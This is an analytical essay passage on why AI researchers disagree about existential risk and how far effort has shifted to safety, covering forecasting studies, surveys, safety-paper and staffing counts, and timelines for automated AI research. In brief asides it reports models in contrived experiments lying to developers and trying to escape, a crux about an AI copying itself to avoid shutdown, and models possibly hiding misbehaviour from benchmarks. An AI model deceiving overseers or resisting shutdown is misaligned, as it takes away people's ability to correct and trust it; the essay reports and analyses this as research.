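There are also more mundane explanations. In comments on the announcement, several participants complained about having to argue with anonymous strangers in written threads. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by the time it came. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The two groups also differed socially: 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament was partly a dispute between subcultures.

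In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute later reviewed the 38 forecasting questions whose answers were known by then and found that both groups had underestimated AI. On four tests, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%. The experts had put the chance of AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3%. AI achieved this in July 2025.

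The more worried group was less wrong about how fast AI would progress, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. A person's accuracy was also unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, so deferring to the better forecasters wouldn't tell participants whom to believe about extinction.

### Looking for evidence that would settle the matter

In April and May 2023 the institute gave a smaller group a different task. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff of the charity that paid for the project. Participants had to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours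 on the project and the median worried participant 31. The institute describes the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

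Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't be the main reason they disagreed. They also didn't expect very different things to happen by 2030. One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement, was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Based on the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

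An example from the institute shows why one piece of evidence changes a sceptic's estimate so little. The sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some alarming event a 20% chance of happening. The estimate rises to 3.37% if the event happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. (The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the original 1%.) By the institute's measures this crux is fairly informative, yet even if the event happens, the sceptic's estimate is still far below the 25% where the worried group began. Several such events could raise it much further, depending on how much new information each one added.

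The two groups wanted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps, but said they would respond to a demonstration that an AI was seeking power or had become able to do something dangerous. The worried group cared more about how alignment research was going. Whether their own peers changed their minds would also be highly informative to both groups. The institute thinks this is probably more because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information than because they want to fit in. Either way, a few respected people who change their minds could persuade others, and if nobody does so first, everyone may keep their current view.

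The two groups also disagreed less than their estimates of 0.12% and 20% suggest. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100. They gave similar odds, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried, that AI would severely harm humanity at some point in the next thousand years. The worried participants expected AI to displace people as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Some sceptics regarded even a 1% risk as alarmingly high. One saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a small chance of disaster and a 25% chance, so persuading that person to raise their estimate would serve little purpose.

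Some of the gap may also come from how people express uncertainty as a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a die with one side that is known to have a star and three more that might. Someone asked how confident they are of rolling a star could say one in six, counting only the known star, but if asked whether a star could come up, they could say four in six, counting the possible stars too. Two people with the same knowledge of AI could give different estimates of its risk for the same reason.

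Researchers in other fields show this kind of stubbornness too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars from outside AI described what happened when they ran joint studies with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Newcomers and old hands

Researchers may dismiss the warnings because they have never heard the case for them. Field (2025) tested this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). He received 111 responses, from about 10% of the people he emailed. Most respondents were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers.

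Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool without goals of its own that its owners could always turn off, and the other saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group worried less, wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. A third of all respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that nearly any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on.

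Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risks should start by explaining the basic concepts. This may be sensible, but a correlation can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who find the risks far-fetched have little reason to study the concepts, and some of the correlation comes from safety researchers, who were both knowledgeable and worried. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration could explain the other side's case and still rejected it.

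Researchers' ignorance also did not mean they were indifferent. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, and holding both helps explain how researchers can approve of safety research without doing much of it.

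A poll at Harvard in March 2026 gives some direct evidence that newcomers' views are easier to change. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a questionnaire both before and after the event. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

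Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have caused the difference.

We can't tell from the poll how AI researchers would react. Most of the audience came from outside academia and had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their estimates were already ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who also helped write up the results. The newcomers became much more confident as well as more worried. After an hour with one advocate, that could mean they had understood the argument or that they hadn't yet heard the best replies to it.

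### Why researchers reject the warnings

The objections have been much the same for years, and some have aged better than others.

Many researchers have said that AI lacks abilities it would need to be dangerous. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2018 and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. He has argued that language models don't understand the physical world, can't plan and are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. In early 2022 he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. He said no text explains that the object moves too, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

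Language models now finish long programming jobs by themselves, so the claim that they can't reason or plan is no longer a good reason to dismiss the warnings, at least for work done on a computer. This progress doesn't affect LeCun's other argument, that a wish to dominate comes from evolution and doesn't follow from intelligence. Believers in instrumental convergence reply that no such wish is necessary, just as a person with a train to catch doesn't have to want to dominate anyone to object to being locked in a room.

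Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, made an argument that depends less on what models can do. They argued that AI needs people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations, so a superintelligent machine would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if the whole supply chain were automated, which would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. Robots still lag well behind software, so this argument has weakened less than LeCun's. But the protection it describes is temporary, ending when the automation is complete. The argument also assumes that people would intervene even when they could make money by continuing to automate.

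Richards and colleagues also asked why AI researchers who believed in the danger didn't stop. Because most carried on, the group inferred that these researchers at some level thought extinction was a remote possibility. The race models described earlier suggest they may also have carried on because stopping alone might achieve nothing.

The objection that AGI is too far away to worry about has lost the most force in 2026. Among the researchers in Gates's interviews who expected AGI at all, 32% thought it would come within 50 years and 40% said 50 to 200 years. In Field's survey, 42% still agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Field used a demanding definition of AGI, an AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Today's models don't clearly meet that definition across the sciences, but they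 have solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, so it is hard to argue that AGI won't arrive until next century.

Other critics object to prioritising extinction risk and say little about dates. After the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major answered that the harms to worry about were already here, including exploited workers, a flood of synthetic media and power concentrated in a few companies. Richards and colleagues add that attention is limited, since legislators pass only so many laws a year. They also argue that rules meant for a rogue superintelligence, such as limits on releasing models openly, could make it harder to hold companies to account now. They compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which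 the prospect of an infinite loss makes even the slightest chance of it worth acting on.

The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is tiny, and many researchers put it at 5% or more. The point about attention is stronger, but Richards and colleagues didn't measure how much one concern displaces the other, and some work serves both. They themselves supported continued research on AI that manipulates people. Greater capabilities don't refute the objection about attention, since someone can accept that AI is powerful and still think surveillance is more urgent.

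The remaining objection is that safety will come from ordinary engineering. Many of the people Gates interviewed expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or to catch problems in testing before release. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and argue that hospitals, banks and governments take decades to reorganise around a new technology, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. In that time, they argue, people can keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access.

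Software has been an exception to the slow adoption this account describes, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. It is only one industry, and its workers know AI best, so it doesn't show that hospitals will move as fast. But it matters more than most industries because this code is used to build the next models. Critics also reply that testing protects people only if a system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. In contrived experiments, models have lied to their developers and tried to escape. This makes it harder to maintain, as 35% of Field's respondents did, that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that engineers found this behaviour by testing.

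### Two who changed their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. In interviews that spring, he gave technical reasons for changing his mind. GPT-4 seemed to hold far more knowledge than any one person although it had far fewer connections than a brain, so perhaps its way of learning was better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a model can also each learn something different and then share it almost at once, which people can't do.

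Bengio also changed his mind after ChatGPT, which convinced him that human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed. He wondered publicly why he hadn't worried sooner. He told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year that one reason was how hard it is on the ego to accept that one's life's work might be dangerous.

Hinton and Bengio had both heard the argument before, since they signed the Puerto Rico letter in 2015, but by 2023 the machines had changed. This fits what the sceptics in the forecasting study said about themselves, that theory didn't move them but a demonstration might. But people aren't always right about why they changed their minds, and Hinton and Bengio were old colleagues who may have influenced each other. LeCun, who was just as close to the work, saw the same models and drew the opposite conclusion.

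### Who does the persuading

If peers matter as much as the forecasters said, the effect of a warning depends on who delivers it and how. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) argued that advocates of safer AI had focused on extrinsic measures, such as rules and incentives imposed on researchers from outside. He thought intrinsic measures, which get researchers to want safe designs themselves, were at least as important. These include building social norms, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, and framing safety as something a good engineer would care about.

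Baum argued that the success of rules can depend on how the people subject to them react, though he did not oppose rules themselves. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he runs, he notes that most dog owners obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs even though police rarely enforce them. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because it would turn the act into a protest. AI researchers who felt insulted or bullied might likewise become more resistant to change.

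These examples come from outside AI, as Baum acknowledges, and the flag ban is hypothetical. Nobody has shown that outside pressure made AI researchers more reckless. The historical evidence is also mixed. Joliot-Curie brushed off two outsiders in 1939, and biologists heeded the leaders of their own field in 1974, as Baum would predict. But the government's rules on recombinant DNA, backed by grant money, also worked, perhaps because biologists had helped to write them.

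The most relevant evidence about AI researchers is a small pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). In it, 28 machine-learning researchers rated introductions to AI safety by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. The researchers preferred technical pieces, which were mostly by other machine-learning researchers. They rated a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, highest and philosophical essays that effective altruists admire lowest. They complained about speculation and appeals to fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

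Safety advocates have drawn similar lessons about themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them. The mistakes they most often saw in their own movement included relying too much on theory, being insular and putting people off with extreme views. Several blamed MIRI, but McLean couldn't find anyone from MIRI to give the other side. In the introduction to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates warned young effective altruists against treating researchers as "influenceable proto-EAs" who would respond to whatever had convinced the effective altruists themselves.

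However, researchers can like an essay without being persuaded by it. Readers of the pilot study pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have preferred it because it leaves out the part they reject. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy it and carry on as before. Another hoped it would start people thinking and make them more receptive months later. A third objected to this reasoning, saying that advocates should choose arguments because they are true, regardless of how well they are received.

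Baum later tried to find common ground with the critics who care more about present harms. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that the dispute over near-term and long-term AI distracts from a more important one, between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who build it to benefit society. This division leaves out people who build AI for money or to beat a rival, who have become much more important since then.

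To test how much the writer's status matters, a reader of the pilot study suggested giving researchers the same essays with the writers' names swapped. Some would then think a famous machine-learning scientist had written the philosopher's piece. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but said the team was unlikely to have the time, the money or enough willing researchers to run the test.

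## Counts of papers, staff and money: how far effort has moved to safety

Researchers' support for giving safety more priority barely rose between 2019 and 2023, but they now publish far more safety research. At three leading machine-learning conferences, 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3%) were about AI safety in 2019, compared with 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. Other counts put the share at about 2%, or show it flat for years, because they use different definitions of safety and different totals.

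### Three counts of papers

For the conference count, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and sorted them into four classes. The safety class covered misalignment and the dangers of frontier models. Truthfulness, reliability and explainability formed another class, ethics and fairness a third, and general capabilities took the rest. Safety's share crept up to 1.5% in 2023, then jumped to 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. (The 2026 figure covers two of the three conferences.)

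The jump followed ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so some researchers were probably responding to the warnings. Researchers also suddenly had capable language models to study, and companies wanted models that customers couldn't prompt into misbehaving. The count can't separate these motives. It also depends on how researchers describe their work, since one sentence about safety in a paper's abstract might be enough for the paper to be counted as safety research.

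Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to one of those organisations or to a funder of safety research, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, is by far the most frequent charitable funder, but only 120 of the 2,328 safety papers credit it. The search missed some links, but probably not enough to suggest that a few rich donors are paying for the whole trend.

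The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counts papers on responsible AI, a broader category that includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. A keyword search of papers from six conferences, two of which specialise in ethics and society, found 329 responsible AI papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. But at the four general conferences, they made up about 8% of papers in 2025, roughly the same as in 2019.

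Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers, eight of them on responsible AI, and then every topic grows 4.6-fold, as responsible AI did. The conference now has 460 papers, about 37 of them on responsible AI. Responsible AI has gained 29 papers and the other topics 331, but its share is still 8%. The share matters more than the absolute number if each advance in capabilities creates new problems for safety researchers to solve, and less if making AI safe takes a fixed amount of work.

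The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts AI safety articles across the whole English-language literature. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that analysts labelled articles by hand and ETO then trained a classifier to imitate them. The definition includes robustness, bias and explainability as well as alignment, but leaves out most work on privacy and public policy. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output more than quadrupled in that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) took the same percentage, from an earlier version of the analysis, as a sign that there was more talk about safety than data.

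ETO's definition of safety research is much broader than the one in the conference count, but its share is smaller because its total includes all AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on medical applications between 2019 and 2024, about a tenth of that total, which implies about two million AI articles. In the same years, American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the world's total (the full table is in ETO's *AI safety*), which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The newer share is therefore a little under 3%, but these figures are so rough that the share may not have risen at all.

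| Count | What it includes as safety | What it compares safety with | Latest share | Trend in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Misalignment and frontier-model dangers | Papers at three machine-learning conferences | 8.3% (2026) | Up from 0.3% in 2019 |
| Stanford HAI | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | Papers at four general AI conferences | About 8% (2025) | Roughly flat since 2019 |
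| ETO | Robustness, bias, explainability, alignment and more | All English-language AI articles | About 2% (2018–2023) | Little clear change |

The broad counts also give some evidence about China, where the surveys reach few people. ETO found that the number of safety articles with Chinese-affiliated authors grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American ones. In Stanford HAI's count, China overtook the United States in 2025, with 812 responsible AI papers to 394. Chinese researchers are taking up AI safety in its broad sense, but these figures don't show how many work on loss of control.

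### What the safety papers are about

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers in the narrow conference count. Another 457 concern alignment training, and 584 concern making models robust to attack or attacking them to find their weaknesses. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, which means keeping people safe even if a model is working against them. Conference counts leave out much of this work because safety researchers often publish it as reports or blog posts, but the problems in the gravest warnings still get a small share of the attention.

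People who worry more about present harms would find other gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of corporate AI papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. It also found that only academics were still doing research on ethics and bias. A rise in frontier safety papers does little to answer critics who asked for research on present harms instead.

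### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether better results on safety tests reflect progress on safety. For a large set of language models, they combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then checked how closely that score correlated with the models' results on various safety benchmarks. Where the correlation is high, a company can improve its safety result just by training a more capable model, and then present the improvement as safety work.

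Many of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, including a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others did not, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look less safe. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers design benchmarks whose scores don't rise with capability alone, and focus on problems that won't go away as models get better.

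A high correlation doesn't make a safety property unimportant, though. A model that stops giving people dangerous medical advice is safer even if it stopped because it learned more medicine. The critique is more useful as advice about where extra effort is needed, since companies already have commercial reasons to improve capabilities. A correlation across past models also may not hold in future ones. A more capable model might know more about ethics and be better at hiding that it doesn't act on that knowledge, which would make the benchmark even more misleading.

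There is also evidence that some safety work isn't just capabilities work labelled as safety. Stanford HAI describes recent studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI made others worse, and gains in safety sometimes reduced accuracy. A company that accepts lower accuracy in exchange for safety gives up something it could have sold.

Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks and did not classify papers, so we can't tell from their results how much of the rise in safety papers is safetywashing. Alignment training is probably the topic most open to it, because it also makes models more useful. Removing every paper on alignment training would cut the total in the conference count by a fifth, far less than the growth since 2019.

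### Staff

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance and policy. A similar count found about 400 in 2022. The technical group was growing by 21% a year, which would double it in a little over three and a half years.

The estimate counts staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses several Chinese groups and people who study the same problems without calling their work AI safety, many of them at universities. The careers charity 80,000 Hours includes more researchers at large labs and universities in its count, and says several thousand people work on major AI risks.

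Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked only at AI companies and guessed that all their safety-focused staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat, a site that summarises AI news, gives the column's total as about 373 people at four labs, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three. The estimate of 1,100 includes only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI. Most of that difference must come from whom each count includes, although OpenAI also grew between the two.

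The 3.4% figure probably understates safety's share of research, since the 11,000 employees presumably include salespeople and lawyers. It also predates Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety later in 2026. But the share can fall without anyone leaving a safety team. Mentat notes that OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce within the year, so it would have had to hire almost 200 more safety staff to keep the same share of its staff on safety.

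### Money

The figures for safety spending are the least reliable. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts it at between $700 million and $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for capabilities, which makes safety about 1%. The answer changes with the comparison:

- Private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Safety spending is between 0.2% and 0.4% of that.
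- Four large American cloud companies expect capital spending of about $733 billion in 2026, as Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, reports. Safety spending is less than 0.2% of that.

Neither data-centre spending nor private investment is a fair comparison for safety spending. The cloud companies' data centres also serve ordinary customers, and private investors put money into many firms that never train a frontier model. The right comparison is between safety and capabilities spending within the labs' research budgets, which outsiders mostly can't see.

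The total spent on safety can also be much larger if safety is defined broadly. In a survey cited by Stanford HAI, 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, which includes lawyers and software. Very little of that money will help anyone control a superhuman machine. Public funding is modest by comparison. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft American bill from 2026 that would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year.

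Safety research wouldn't grow in proportion to its funding, at least at first. EA Crux Project guesses that the field could use 70 to 85% of a $1–2 billion budget well, but only 30 to 50% of $10–30 billion. It expects the field to run short of trained people first, then organisations, then clear research directions. The shortage of trained people is real, and it was one of Ord's reasons for recruiting early.

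### Work that the counts miss

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that the analysis hadn't covered. The analysis also leaves out unpublished work, which is most of what labs do.

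Another reader raised the more basic problem that labs rarely publish research that would help a rival improve its frontier models, while many are willing to publish safety work. Safety is therefore probably a smaller share of their research than their publications suggest. But labs also do some safety work that they never publish, such as fixing a flaw before release, which makes safety's share look smaller than it is. A third reader thought counting was pointless because, in their view, none of the labs' safety work could prevent extinction and safety teams only make the companies harder to shut down. Counts can't settle that dispute, because they don't measure whether the work helps.

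AI systems now do part of the research, but no headcount includes them. If a lab had five safety researchers and 95 capabilities researchers, and AI made each safety researcher five times as productive and each capabilities researcher ten times, safety's share of the work would fall from 5% to 2.6% without anyone changing jobs. AI could easily speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because a program can check whether a model scores higher on a test, while judging whether the model is trustworthy still takes people. But a lab can reassign thousands of AI agents to safety much faster than it could retrain its staff.

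Computing power is therefore a better measure than staff, and OpenAI used it in 2023 when it pledged 20% of its computing power to alignment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in 2026, gives figures on how the company allocates its own computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. If other labs did the same, people could compare labs without relying on blog posts. But AI companies have generally become less transparent. Stanford HAI reports that their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in what they disclosed about computing power.

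### Whether this is a change of course

Machine-learning researchers who publish at the main conferences have begun to change course, if that means choosing to work on safety far more often than before. The shift is too large to be explained by how papers were classified, and most of it happened within three years.

Researchers have not heeded safety warnings if that means turning away from capabilities research. Between 2023 and 2025, the three conferences added 643 safety papers a year and 4,987 on everything else. Some researchers must have switched to safety, but the field as a whole added safety work while continuing to expand the rest.

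In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The four labs in Olson's count had 3.4% of their staff on safety in early 2026, so they were probably far below that target. Conference papers don't measure spending, but if safety's share of them keeps rising by two percentage points a year, it will reach a third in about 2038. If it keeps growing by 37% a year, as it did between 2025 and 2026, it will reach a third in about 2030. Only the faster growth fits the timelines of under ten years that many forecasters now give.

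Nobody derived the figure of a third from the amount of work needed, so a field could reach it and still not finish the work in time, especially if much of that work has the serial depth Ord described.

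## Forecasts and measures of automation: how much time and influence researchers have left

Some forecasters expect AI to be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2027. Researchers would then lose most of their influence over the labs. Even if safety's share of conference papers grows fast enough to reach a third in 2030, that would be about three years too late in these forecasters' view.

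### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan used in the race model described earlier, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

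In November 2026 the group moved back towards the scenario's dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

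The main new evidence that Lifland and colleagues used was a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that an index combining the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's help alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

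They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Run the group's model, keeping only the cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
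| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but most rely on about a year of data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. The group also published in a hurry and couldn't confidently explain why its August model had been so inaccurate.

METR's estimate is uncertain too. It falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included, and 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests are. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to attribute to AI. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause this time, but outsiders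 can't check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have gained from appearing to make rapid progress. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down while METR was doing the study, so the result was also awkward for the company. METR took no payment, and few outsiders have seen so much of a frontier lab's data. METR's finding deserves considerable weight as evidence that progress has accelerated, but less as a measurement of how much of the acceleration AI caused.

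### Forecasters who expect slower progress

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, found that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because labs had been increasing the computing they spent on reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base and can't keep doing that once it makes up a large part of their budget. If METR is right about Anthropic, the slowdown had not reached that company by October. Even with the predicted slowdown, the analysis gave a median of three years to AGI, which would have seemed extremely short to the researchers who answered "2047" in 2023.

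The AI blog Second Thoughts was more sceptical, noting that by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI was providing only 17% of the research speed-up that *AI 2027* had predicted by that point. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to the scenario, but the blog argued that they are poor measures of AI's real-world abilities. Someone from the forecasting group replied that the labs' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Unlike benchmark scores, revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but customers mostly don't use them to design new models. METR's study addressed the gap in research speed-up more directly and found a much larger effect.

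### Why the forecasts have missed in both directions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had forecast in AI 2027. They later raised that estimate to 75%. By November, if METR was right, progress on a different measure, AI's contribution to research, was five months ahead of their forecast.

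Their dates have also changed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a lab's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made few changes to their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but they described a weakness of their original method, which extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. Nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a programmer, or whether any length would be enough.

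The same measurement of AI's abilities can lead to different forecasts of when AI could replace programmers, depending on how long the tasks it must handle are and how fast it progresses toward them. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours. If that length grows tenfold a year, AI will reach 160-hour tasks, about a month's work, in one year and 16,000-hour tasks, about eight years' work, in three. If it grows threefold a year, AI will take about two years to reach the first threshold and six to reach the second.

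Forecasting errors also differ by group. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Anyone who heard company leaders promise something in six months and expected it in six to eighteen would have done well. Todd's own forecast, which critics had dismissed as hype, was too slow.

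Leaders see new models before anyone else, but they also benefit from excitement about them. Four of the five prominent predictions that had come due in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had failed. In one, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The news site The Decoder has since reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes over 90% of the company's code, so for one company he was wrong mainly about the date. In another, Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. He was fairly accurate about how well programs would read scans, but radiologists do other things too, and hospitals still employ them. Forecasts of automated research could fail for the same reason if choosing and interpreting experiments turns out to need something the tests don't measure.

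Given this record, no single year is reliable enough to plan around. But halving the AI Futures Project's estimate would still leave more than a one-in-four chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is too high to plan as if researchers had a decade.

### Whether AI can speed up safety research enough

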